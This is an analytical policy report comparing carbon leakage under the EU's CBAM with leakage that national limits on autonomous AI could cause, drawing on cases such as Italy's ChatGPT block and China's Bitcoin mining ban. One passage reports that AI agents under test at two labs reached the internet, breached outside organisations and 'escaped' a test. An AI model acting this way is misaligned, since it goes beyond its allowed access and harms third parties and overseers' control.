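CBAM gives no refund on exports, so European steelmakers' costs in foreign markets will rise as their free permits are phased out. For a European mill whose emissions equal the benchmark, the extra cost per tonne of steel is €3 in 2026, €51 in 2030 and €106 from 2034. These figures are the same as those in the last column of the table because an importer's deduction shrinks at the same rate as the mill's free permits.

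The European Commission's *establishing the Temporary Decarbonisation Fund* (2025) proposed money for producers that remain at risk of leakage. EY reports that the fund would start in 2028 and cover goods made in 2026 and 2027. In the example, the lost permits are worth €3 and €5 per tonne in those years, so the proposal would have stopped covering goods just before the costs became serious.

Members of the European Parliament want a larger scheme that runs from 2027 to 2029, includes fertiliser producers and is open to every firm that uses CBAM goods as inputs, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. EUROMETAL's *ENVI adopts draft reports on CBAM extension, decarbonisation fund* reports that Parliament's environment committee approved its version, which includes support for some exporters, by 59 votes to 16 in July 2026. Even that version would leave exporters without help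 in the 2030s. The fund is a separate bill from the changes agreed on 1 December.

Legislators also fought over a clause that would let the Commission suspend the charge for particular goods. *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch* (Makuch, 2026) reports that member governments accepted the clause in June but made it harder to use. Parliament voted it down in September, and the December deal restored it with strict conditions. According to Silva, Nick Ogilvie of CarbonChain, a carbon accounting company, told reporters that import prices must be 62% above their five-year average for six months before the Commission can suspend the charge. If steel had averaged €700 a tonne, its price would have to stay above €1,134. The suspension could last for up to one year in any ten.

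The conditions are so strict that the clause may never be used for steel, but the threat of suspension still affects investment in a way that a one-year gap in revenue doesn't. A company deciding whether to build a low-carbon mill in Europe needs the charge to last for decades, and it has seen governments insist on a way to suspend the charge before anyone had paid it.

### Whether CBAM spread carbon pricing

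Foreign governments can respond to the charge by pricing carbon themselves. In the earlier deduction example, the exporting country collected €15 per tonne of steel, money that would otherwise have gone to the EU. This makes a carbon price attractive for steel bound for Europe. It is less attractive for the rest of the country's output, typically 94% to 99% of the total, because the carbon price is an extra cost there with no European charge to deduct it from.

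The November 2026 rules allow a deduction for a foreign carbon price only if it also applies to goods sold in the country that imposes it. A tax only on exports to the EU, which a government interested only in the revenue would choose, doesn't qualify. Fischer and Mehling give an economic reason for this requirement. A foreign steelmaker that paid for carbon only on its European sales would still have much lower average costs than a European one, and could use that advantage to take customers in other markets.

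They argue that the spread of carbon pricing may already be CBAM's most important effect on the climate. Between 2019, when the EU announced the plan, and August 2025, the number of carbon taxes and trading systems outside the EU rose from 32 to 57. They cite a study by Bahí and co-authors, which found that countries with more trade exposed to CBAM were significantly more likely to announce or adopt a carbon price. Several large emitters have named CBAM as a main reason for doing so. Earlier efforts to prepare developing countries for carbon pricing, by contrast, often failed because of domestic opposition.

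The count of 57 is weak evidence by itself. It gives a small regional tax the same weight as China's national market and doesn't reflect the level of the carbon price. It also presumably includes the UK's trading system, which began in 2021 because the UK had left the EU's. China had been running regional carbon markets for years before the EU announced CBAM. The finding about exposed countries is better evidence, because it compares countries that had more reason to respond with those that had less. But countries that sell a lot of steel to Europe are also likely to have other ties to it, including hopes of joining the EU, which could lead them to copy European climate policy even without CBAM.

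CBAM would deserve attention even if it caused only a small part of the potential spread of carbon pricing abroad. The imports it covers account for between 0.15% and 0.6% of world emissions. Fischer and Mehling cite an estimate from a 2025 paper that Mehling wrote with Dolphin and Ritz. It found that new systems in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam, together with the extension of China's market to industry, could cover a further 12.5%. If CBAM caused a tenth of that, it would extend carbon pricing to at least twice as many emissions as it covers directly. However, covering emissions isn't the same as reducing them, and a system that gives away nearly all its permits may change little at first.

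Most likely, CBAM sped up the adoption of carbon prices in countries where officials already wanted them, by giving exporters a reason to drop their opposition. This fits the simulation by Clausing and colleagues, in which a border charge made adopting a carbon price cheaper for outside countries but not profitable. If so, the incentive depends on the EU recognising foreign carbon prices predictably, and the EU did not publish its rules for doing so until eleven months after the charge began.

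### Objections and requests for exemptions

India and China have opposed the charge while developing carbon markets that will reduce it. Before the UN climate conference in Baku in 2024, China asked on behalf of itself, Brazil, India and South Africa for a formal discussion of unilateral trade measures adopted in the name of climate policy. The four countries complain that rich countries caused most past emissions and are now passing part of the cost of dealing with them to poorer ones. A government can think the charge unfair and still adopt a carbon price so that it collects the money itself.

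The complaint has some merit on revenue. Fischer and Mehling, who favour CBAM, accept that sending money from developing countries' exports to the EU budget fits poorly with the principles of the Paris climate agreement. They suggest letting exporters buy extra permits or carbon credits at home until their carbon costs match the EU price, which would keep the incentive to cut emissions but leave the revenue in the exporting country. A May 2026 draft of the deduction rules capped international credits at 10% of a producer's emissions, because such credits have often failed to deliver the promised cuts.

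The poorest exporters may have neither a carbon price to deduct nor verifiers to confirm that a plant's emissions are below the default value. Fischer and Mehling propose an exception for them. Their exports are small enough that an exception would do little harm to the climate, although a broad one could attract dirty producers from elsewhere.

The United States has sought easier terms without offering a carbon price. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the European Commission took note of American concerns about small and medium-sized businesses and promised to work on further flexibility in applying CBAM, beyond the 50-tonne threshold. That threshold exempts those who import small amounts from any country, but it doesn't help with a large shipment from an American mill. The EU would give up little by simplifying the paperwork for such shipments. A lower charge would be harder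 to limit to American goods, because an Indian steelmaker could reasonably ask why it had to pay for carbon at home to get a reduction that its American competitor received without doing so.

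## How leakage would work for limits on autonomous AI

Leakage from an autonomy limit would be a rise in unsupervised AI work in other countries. If a country's rule eliminates 100,000 unsupervised credit decisions a year at home and causes 60,000 more abroad, the leakage ratio is 60%.

AI activity is harder to count than carbon. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for computing power, which cloud providers already log and bill, but warns that "Compute is not harm". Computing power is an especially poor measure of autonomy, because the lender's software does the same computing whether or not an employee approves the result. Counting unsupervised actions comes closer to measuring what the rule restricts, but it counts a wrongly refused loan the same as an attack on a hospital's network.

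### What replaces each carbon channel

Strict autonomy limits are so new that the observed cases in this table come from other kinds of rules.

| Carbon channel | Counterpart for an autonomy limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales of goods | Lost sales of AI-made services | Inferred |
| Relocated plants | Relocated developers, data centres or computing work | Mostly inferred; observed in a copyright case |
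| Cheaper fuel | Chips freed for unrestricted users | Inferred |
| Cleaner technology that spreads | Safer designs that spread | Observed for other product rules, with exceptions |
| None | Open model weights | Spread of models observed; switching because of a rule inferred |

Lost sales depend on who the customer is. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that consumers won't leave the EU to escape its AI rules, but that some businesses might. A hedge fund could move its assets if a regulated financial product became too expensive. A manufacturer that uses AI-controlled machinery would probably keep its existing factory in the EU because moving is costly, but it might build the next one elsewhere. It could still sell to Europe, since the draft AI Act they studied didn't cover ordinary goods made with such machinery.

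A rule that covers everyone who serves domestic customers protects domestic firms at home but not abroad. If a domestic engineering firm must have staff approve every AI-made design, it may lose clients abroad to rivals that don't have to. Lost exports also caused most of the EU's carbon leakage in the simulation by Campolmi and colleagues.

Leakage may not require a company to move any staff or equipment. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes between AI companies that relocate and those that only shift their computing work to countries with lower standards. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres would push computing into other jurisdictions, and notes that consumption is harder to move. Both arguments are based on incentives rather than measurements.

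Leakage has been observed in copyright law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe how Google scanned books for its Google Books service in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. Europeans could use the finished service, but Google avoided liability in the EU because the scanning had not taken place there. Google had to move only the legally sensitive step, and a company could likewise run unsupervised AI agents abroad and send only their finished work home.

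Large computing jobs can move to only a limited number of countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI uses. By another estimate, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. An American rule would therefore cover much of the available capacity, while a European one would leave most of it uncovered. This concentration makes it harder to relocate a model's development than its use, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than building it.

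AI companies have encouraged the fear of relocation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a warning from OpenAI that development will move to countries with minimal oversight. The paper responds that China, the rival usually meant in such warnings, has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023. Regulators there held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Firms in China therefore do face regulation, but a security assessment before launch doesn't stop them from running agents unsupervised afterwards. If unsupervised agents speed up research on better AI, a country that permits them could gain a compounding advantage.

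Cheaper computing is the counterpart of cheaper fuel. Suppose a ban on some autonomous uses reduces a country's demand by 100,000 chips, but manufacturers still produce the same number. The price falls until buyers elsewhere take those 100,000 chips. If they use a quarter of them for unsupervised agents, leakage through this channel is about 25%. Supply may well respond this little to price in the short run, since a single company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of these chips, and Lancieri and colleagues say that scarce expertise limits how fast capacity can grow.

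However, a rule that requires human approval may not free any chips, because the software does its computing before an employee signs off. Any effect on prices would also be hard to detect. Gomes cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

Safer designs could produce negative leakage, as better wind turbines did for carbon. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that the risk checks the EU requires could reveal faults that companies then fix worldwide, partly because an American court might ask why a company had ignored a known fault. They also consider that companies might instead make their European products different, so that a fault found in them wouldn't count as a warning about products sold elsewhere.

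A rule could also create demand for better oversight tools, such as software that reliably picks out the few credit decisions that need a person's attention. Foreign lenders might then adopt that software voluntarily to avoid bad loans.

### Open model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it without the developer's involvement. The closest equivalent in steelmaking would be a furnace that anyone could copy for free. A downloaded model doesn't pass through a port, so customs officers can't inspect it as they would a shipment of steel.

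Gomes argues that no single country can contain the spread of open models. The hosting site Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and free tools let people run compressed versions of them on ordinary computers. Many of these models are too small to trigger the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which apply by default above 10^25 training operations. A rule on use could still cover them, because it would require a lender to have a person approve each decision, whatever model the lender used.

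Gomes also argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand towards offshore providers and informal use. The evidence for this is indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Such non-compliance makes the reduction at home smaller, which is different from an increase abroad. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips past export controls, and stopping the movement of a file would be even harder than stopping hardware.

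Events in the summer of 2026 are weak evidence for the argument, though they seem to fit it. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that in June the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights. Moonshot had almost certainly begun work on K3 before June, and the sequence doesn't show that anyone switched to it from Anthropic's models.

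Open models make leakage easier because anyone a rule drives away can readily switch to them. Their use counts as leakage only when the rule causes it, so a Brazilian company that would have run Kimi K3 unsupervised anyway adds nothing to the ratio. Open models also weaken rules on developers more than rules on use. If a country forbade its laboratories to release highly autonomous models, its residents could still download foreign ones.

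### Where the harm falls

The harm from an AI error may stay in one country, unlike the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. If a foreign lender's software wrongly refuses foreign borrowers, the home country's residents lose nothing. Other harms cross borders easily. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that propaganda and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets) can target people in any country.

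In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and hacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. In October, the European Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

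These incidents show how an agent can harm people who never chose to use it, but they are not examples of leakage, because there is no sign that a European rule pushed the tests abroad. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, 2024) treats cross-border harm and firms moving to avoid rules as separate reasons for international cooperation. A unilateral rule faces the greatest difficulty where both apply.

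A simple calculation combines the two:

net protection = home reduction − *s* × *k* × foreign increase

Here *s* is the share of the harm from foreign activity that reaches the home country, and *k* is how dangerous a unit of activity is abroad compared with at home. The illustration below uses invented numbers and assumes a rule cuts unsupervised activity at home by 100 units and increases it abroad by 60.

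| Case | *s* | *k* | Net protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays mostly where people use the AI | 0.1 | 1 | 94 |
| Harm crosses borders freely | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Harm crosses freely and foreign use is twice as dangerous | 1 | 2 | −20 |

The leakage ratio is 60% in all three cases, but the rule is almost fully effective in one and harmful in another. For carbon, *s* and *k* are both 1, because carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it. The rule makes the home country less safe when *s* × *k* is greater than 1 divided by the leakage ratio. That threshold is about 1.7 at 60% leakage and about 7 at 14%, the average in Branger and Quirion's review of carbon simulations.

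Credit decisions and driverless taxis probably have a very low *s*, and agents that can break into computer networks probably have a high one. *k* is harder to guess. Gomes expects restrictions to move AI use from places where auditors can see some of it to places with minimal oversight, which would put *k* above 1. But *k* could be below 1 if the work went to a foreign firm that supervised its AI more carefully than the law required.

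The calculation counts only harm to the home country. A government that cared equally about foreigners would set *s* to 1 for every use, and the protection from limiting credit decisions would fall from 94 to 40. Many governments would accept counting only domestic harm for credit decisions, but they could hardly call a rule successful if it only moved a serious danger to poorer countries.

### What it costs to leave or to stay

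The steel mill in the earlier example stayed put because moving cost more than it saved. But software has no freight costs. Suppose a bank saves €6 on every credit decision it moves to an overseas subsidiary, and the subsidiary costs €200,000 a year to run. Moving pays once the bank makes more than about 33,000 decisions a year, and at 100,000 it gains €400,000 a year. The bank saves nothing by moving, however, if the limit on autonomous AI covers anyone who lends to borrowers in the home country.

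A carbon price adds a known cost to each tonne emitted, whereas requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions adds both cost and delay. Suppose an agent completes a 50-step job in five minutes. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, the approvals add more than eight hours, while a single approval at the end adds ten minutes. The burden therefore depends on how the law defines an action that needs approval, and on whether the customer minds waiting. A borrower may accept an answer the next morning, but a company under a cyberattack can't wait that long for permission to block the intruder.

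The delay will probably also matter more as AI improves. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that human oversight could become harder as systems become faster and more complex. A steelmaker's carbon bill, by contrast, shrinks as it adopts cleaner technology. Free permits can cover most of that bill, but subsidizing reviewers' wages wouldn't shorten a customer's eight-hour wait.

A rule may also raise or lower the quality of home firms' work relative to that of foreign rivals. If reviewers catch serious mistakes, some customers will pay more for supervised work. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality. But home firms could fall behind if developers keep their best models out of a strictly regulated market.

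Services that must take place where the customer is, such as driverless taxi rides, are much harder to move. Lancieri and colleagues add that police and courts can act against large physical assets, which makes evasion harder. An autonomy limit on such services should therefore cause little leakage at first, but it could still affect investment. A taxi company might send its next thousand driverless cars to a city that doesn't restrict them, much as a steelmaker might build its next furnace abroad.

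### How firms may respond

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game in which a government makes a rule, companies react, and the government adjusts the rule. Companies can comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still supplying the same customers. Those that comply can do so everywhere or only where the law requires it.

When a company complies everywhere, people outside the regulated market also get the safer product. After the EU required a common charging socket, Apple switched to USB-C worldwide, starting with the iPhone 15. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, when rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions only in the EU. A local change like Tesla's causes no leakage unless the company loses sales to a less restricted rival.

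When a company withdraws from the home market, its activity there ends, but customers may replace its product with something worse. Google and Meta left China because they did not want to meet some of its regulatory requirements. Apple and Meta have both held back AI models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation there. Market size affects the decision to leave. If a rule costs €20 million a year to follow, a company will leave a country where it earns €15 million and stay in one where it earns €100 million. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises the concern that the UK's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight".

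Evasion causes the most direct leakage, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it relatively rare, even for digital services. One reason is that governments can extend their laws to cover activity abroad. After a court ruled that Microsoft could withhold emails stored in Europe from the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it. The AI Act has covered foreign suppliers from the start, partly to prevent circumvention, according to a passage from its preamble quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025).

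The judgement that evasion is rare is based on examples rather than a count of cases. Companies can also make evasion easier by encouraging other governments to offer lax rules. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore some of the cost.

The cheapest response may be to stay and comply only on paper. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes proposals by Workday, which makes recruiting software, to regulate AI only when it is the "controlling" factor in an important decision. Workday could then argue that its software merely gathers information for a human decision. The lender could similarly have an employee approve each application in ten seconds instead of ten minutes, which would cut the cost per application from €6 to 10 cents. The lender would then have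 almost no reason to move abroad, but the limit would barely protect its borrowers.

### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the idea that strict European rules spread through the choices of global companies. If it holds for autonomy limits, a unilateral rule could make AI safer abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung make a detailed case for it, based on the draft AI Act and legal scholar Anu Bradford's work. The EU is too large a market for most multinationals to abandon, and its customers can't easily buy elsewhere. A company that has built a compliant version may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere.

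The argument for a single worldwide version is strongest when a rule affects an early stage of development, such as the choice of training data, because a company that wanted a separate version for other markets would have to train and maintain two models. This matters especially for general-purpose models, because many other products depend on them. Makers of medical devices already tend to sell one version worldwide, partly because any change could mean repeating expensive safety studies. Customers may also object to a double standard, and other governments may copy the EU's rules, which would make a single version even more attractive.

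A company will sell one version if

extra cost of complying abroad + sales lost abroad < cost of keeping a second version

Suppose a company's AI makes a million decisions a year outside the EU. If the EU regulates training data, the company could avoid the rule elsewhere only by running a second model, at €5 million a year. Using the compliant model everywhere would cost only an extra €100,000, so the company would do that. If the EU instead requires human approval of each decision, applying the rule abroad would cost €6 million a year, at €6 a decision, while a setting that switches off approval for non-EU customers might cost €50,000. The company would therefore apply the approval rule only in the EU.

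Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge most of this problem. They expect human oversight to add staff costs that rise with the number of customers, and they list it among the requirements that companies might meet with a shallow change made only for the EU. They compare these costs to those of Facebook, which by one 2021 report employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. They also expect outright bans to spread little beyond Europe, because companies can choose not to offer the banned product there. They think spread is unlikely for credit scoring rules too, where national rules already differ and most providers are national or regional.

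Lancieri and colleagues doubt the Brussels effect for a different reason, and predict a patchwork of national rules with occasional cooperation. They argue that many governments see leadership in AI as a matter of national security and won't let the EU write their rules, whereas few cared which charging port Apple used. Their argument is more persuasive for the most advanced models than for software that screens job applicants, which few governments would consider strategic.

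Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in 2022, before the AI Act was final, and it remains untested because the Act's rules on high-risk systems still don't apply. The outcome may differ between a system's design and its use. Building in the controls that Article 14 requires is largely a one-off cost, and a developer that has paid it for Europe has little reason to remove the controls elsewhere. Paying people to use them is a continuing cost, which companies outside Europe could avoid by letting the same system run unattended.

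## What happened when governments restricted digital services and computing alone

Several governments have restricted a digital service or a type of computing when other countries did not. None of these rules limited AI autonomy, but users and firms had a chance to escape them, and machines could be moved out of their reach. Researchers have recorded some of what followed.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

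On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data for training. The block took effect the next day and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Workers in Italy suddenly lost a tool that similar workers in neighbouring countries kept, which gave economists a natural experiment.

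Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used Italy's block on ChatGPT to study programmers. They collected the activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days before the block with four after it began, and tested whether activity changed more in Italy than in the other three countries. If Italian programmers had depended heavily on ChatGPT, they would have produced less, and clients might eventually have hired programmers in France.

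The block had no measurable effect on the share of users who recorded some output each day, which was typically 23%, but Italians closed about a third fewer "issues", the bug reports and small tasks attached to a project. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to record output in the first two working days of the block, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting their time. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, though they also consider that it may just have been a distraction.

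*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a far more alarming figure, a fall of about 50% in Italian developers' output in the first two working days of the block. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. The block lowered the share of these users who published a release on a given day by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4%. The other measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 study replaced this version and used a sample more than four times as large.

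*Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian users' productivity fell 8.7% immediately after the block, so the evidence on programmers is mixed. All these estimates may understate the harm from losing ChatGPT, because some people in Italy kept using it. If losing it cuts a programmer's output by 12%, but a third of programmers get around the block, average output falls by only 8%.

Many Italians looked for a way around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on its first working day, the block raised Google's index of searches for VPNs in Italy, which runs from 0 to 100, by 52 points. The effect faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. This is non-compliance rather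 than leakage, because an Italian who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN is still working in Italy.

Financial analysts provide a closer test of lost business, because analysts in different countries forecast the earnings of the same companies. Using measures that detect AI-generated text, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian analysts used less AI during the block and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. A general loss of interest in Italian companies that month therefore can't explain the gap. The result is evidence of a competitiveness loss, but it doesn't show whether any work moved abroad, because the gap could have opened without foreign analysts issuing more forecasts.

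In an earlier working paper from the same project, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed firms by about 9% during the block. The output lost in April can't alone explain a gap that large, because a company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have feared a much longer restriction, or the exposed firms' shares lagged partly for other reasons.

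A block of less than a month is too short for firms to move staff abroad or cancel an investment. The block also covered only one product, and Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot remained available. Most importantly, the ChatGPT of early 2023 was far weaker than today's agents. It answered questions and drafted short pieces of code for a person to check and use, while agents can complete long programming jobs by themselves. A firm that has handed whole jobs to agents would lose much more if a rule banned those agents, and would have a stronger reason to move the work.

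### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining tested whether computing itself would relocate. Miners compete, using specialised machines, to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner receives new bitcoins and fees. A machine's chance of winning depends on its share of the network's total computing power.

Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, explain why a ban in one country should have little lasting effect on the world total. The network pays out the same number of bitcoins however many machines take part:

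average income per machine = total reward ÷ number of machines

Suppose 100 identical bitcoin-mining machines share €1,000 a day, and each costs €10 a day to run. If a ban shuts down 50 of them, the remaining 50 earn €20 a day each. Anyone who starts a machine in another country then makes €10 a day in profit, so people keep adding machines until there are 100 again. The leakage ratio for computing is therefore 100% if the ban doesn't change the price of bitcoin. The idle machines are easy to move because they fit in containers, need few staff and can run without a connection to the power grid. Ibañez and colleagues cite an estimate that relocation takes up to 55 days.

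The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance publishes the most widely used data on where miners work. In April 2021, its figures put about 46% of the network's computing power in China, 17% in the United States and 8% in Kazakhstan. By August, they showed none in China, 35% in the United States and 18% in Kazakhstan.

Much of that change occurred because Chinese machines shut down, which raised other countries' shares. Even if nobody had moved or added a machine, the American share would have reached 31% and the Kazakh share 15%. The network's total computing power, a better guide to relocation, roughly halved by July and returned to its earlier level around the end of the year. A rising bitcoin price also attracted miners that autumn, so not all of the recovery came from machines moved out of China.

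Some of the machines stayed in China. In September 2021, the Cambridge figures again showed more than a fifth of the network there, and the share was still about 21% in January 2022, the latest month they cover. Miners could hardly have rebuilt so much capacity in a few weeks, so many had probably kept running in secret and hidden their location. Ibañez and colleagues say miners often hide their location with VPNs, and they assume that China still had 15% of the network after January 2022.

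Ibañez and colleagues link the new arrivals in Kazakhstan to higher electricity use and power cuts, and they halve the country's later share in their estimates to reflect restrictions there. A country that attracts work restricted elsewhere may soon want its own limits.

The simulations in the same paper show why the destination matters. A Canadian ban would raise the network's emissions by about 5.6%, because mining would move from Canada's clean electricity to dirtier grids. A ban in Kazakhstan would cut them by about 7.6%. Both figures assume that all the banned mining moves to other countries in proportion to their existing shares, so they aren't evidence that mining does relocate fully.

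A fixed pool of rewards made the relocation of mining almost automatic, but AI services have no such pool. If a rule stops a home bank from making unsupervised credit decisions, foreign banks gain only if borrowers switch to them. Miners also sell an identical service to a worldwide network and need no local customers, so China could not use access to its own market as leverage. The mining ban is therefore better treated as an upper bound on how much computing would move than as a forecast for AI.

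The hidden cryptocurrency mining may be the more worrying precedent. A grid operator can spot a large mine from its electricity use, but not a lender that skips its human checks, because skipping them uses no extra power.

### What data protection law cost without leakage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how firms collect and use personal data. It covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. European and foreign sellers therefore follow the same rules for customers in the EU, which would also be the goal of a border measure for AI.

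The law still hurt businesses. Janssen and co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that it led about a third of them to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Demirer and co-authors found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and the data they processed by 15%, relative to similar American firms. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones.

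These effects come mostly from the rule itself. An app that its developer withdraws hasn't moved to another country, and a firm that deletes customer records it didn't need has done what the law intended. Some of the lost apps may have been profitable only because they exploited users' data. A border charge would not have restored any of them, since foreign developers already had to comply.

The investment result looks more like leakage, but a comparison with the United States can't show whether it is. If European investment falls by €20 million and American investment stays the same, the gap between them widens by €20 million and the leakage ratio is zero. If European investment instead falls by €10 million and that money goes to American firms, the gap widens by the same amount, but the ratio is 100%. The studies of programmers and analysts in Italy have the same weakness, because they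 use unrestricted foreigners as the comparison group.

The same rules can also burden domestic firms more than foreign ones. A European start-up with only European customers must apply the GDPR to its whole business, while an American rival can grow at home first and comply only when it enters Europe. A market-access condition would leave foreign AI firms with the same advantage.

### AI products that reached Europe late

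Companies sometimes respond to a strict rule by keeping a product out of the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. The usual obstacle was data protection law, especially its treatment of personal data used for training.

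The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, so the text of the law can't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, an autonomy limit that clearly defines human approval might keep fewer products off the market than a vaguer rule with no stricter requirements.

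The delays have also become rarer. GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026, although companies offered several specialised models only to selected organisations. Europeans rarely lacked the best model available. The only case in the EU was a 71-day wait for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model. Developers there could build applications with it from the start.

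GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

The count also leaves out other companies. In June 2026, Apple held back its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU, with no launch date. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that Apple said regulators had rejected every proposal it made under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Apple's explanation is weaker evidence than the delay itself, because Apple was still in dispute with those regulators and withholding a popular feature puts pressure on them.

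Surveys of smaller firms suggest a larger problem. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes data from The App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60% of small European technology firms said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones. The 16-point difference is more informative than the 60%, since firms everywhere complain about regulation. The App Association also reports that six in ten EU and UK start-ups and small firms face delayed access to the most advanced models. This is consistent with companies delaying only 11% of releases, because a firm needs to miss only one model to answer yes. However, the group lobbies for the industry, and its members benefit if governments believe regulation is a heavy burden.

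A late release harms European users and may put European firms at a disadvantage. It would cause leakage if, for example, a European company moved its AI work to an American office where the model is available. GovAI counted releases but did not track what customers did while they waited.

### Postponing the AI Act's duties

Fear of lost business can weaken a rule before any firm relocates. EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the Council approved the changes in June, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The official reason was unfinished technical standards, but the newsletter AI Central reports that the deal nearly collapsed a week earlier in a dispute over industrial AI.

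*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, called the proposed delay understandable but argued that it would not solve Europe's competitiveness problems, because it would not provide the scale, capital and technological autonomy that Europe lacks. It added that announcing strict rules and then postponing them would damage the EU's credibility as a rule-setter for other countries. That credibility matters for the Brussels effect, since a company has little reason to redesign its products worldwide for a rule that may not take effect.

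If missing standards caused the delay, the duties should begin on schedule once the standards are ready. If worry about competition from less regulated countries caused it, that worry will still be there in December 2027, and firms will probably ask for another delay.

Neither side had evidence of leakage from these duties, because the duties had never applied. The EU ETS also protected European industry from its first years, by giving out free permits. But the cap on emissions stayed in place under those permits, while the postponement suspends the AI duties altogether.

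### Two American models withdrawn in June 2026

The best recent opportunity to observe users switching came when a US Commerce Department order, issued on 12 June 2026, led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models stayed unavailable to everyone, including Americans, until 1 July. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

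The order was the first to apply US export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. The order therefore restricted supply at its source, and leakage was most likely to occur through customers moving to developers that the US government doesn't control.

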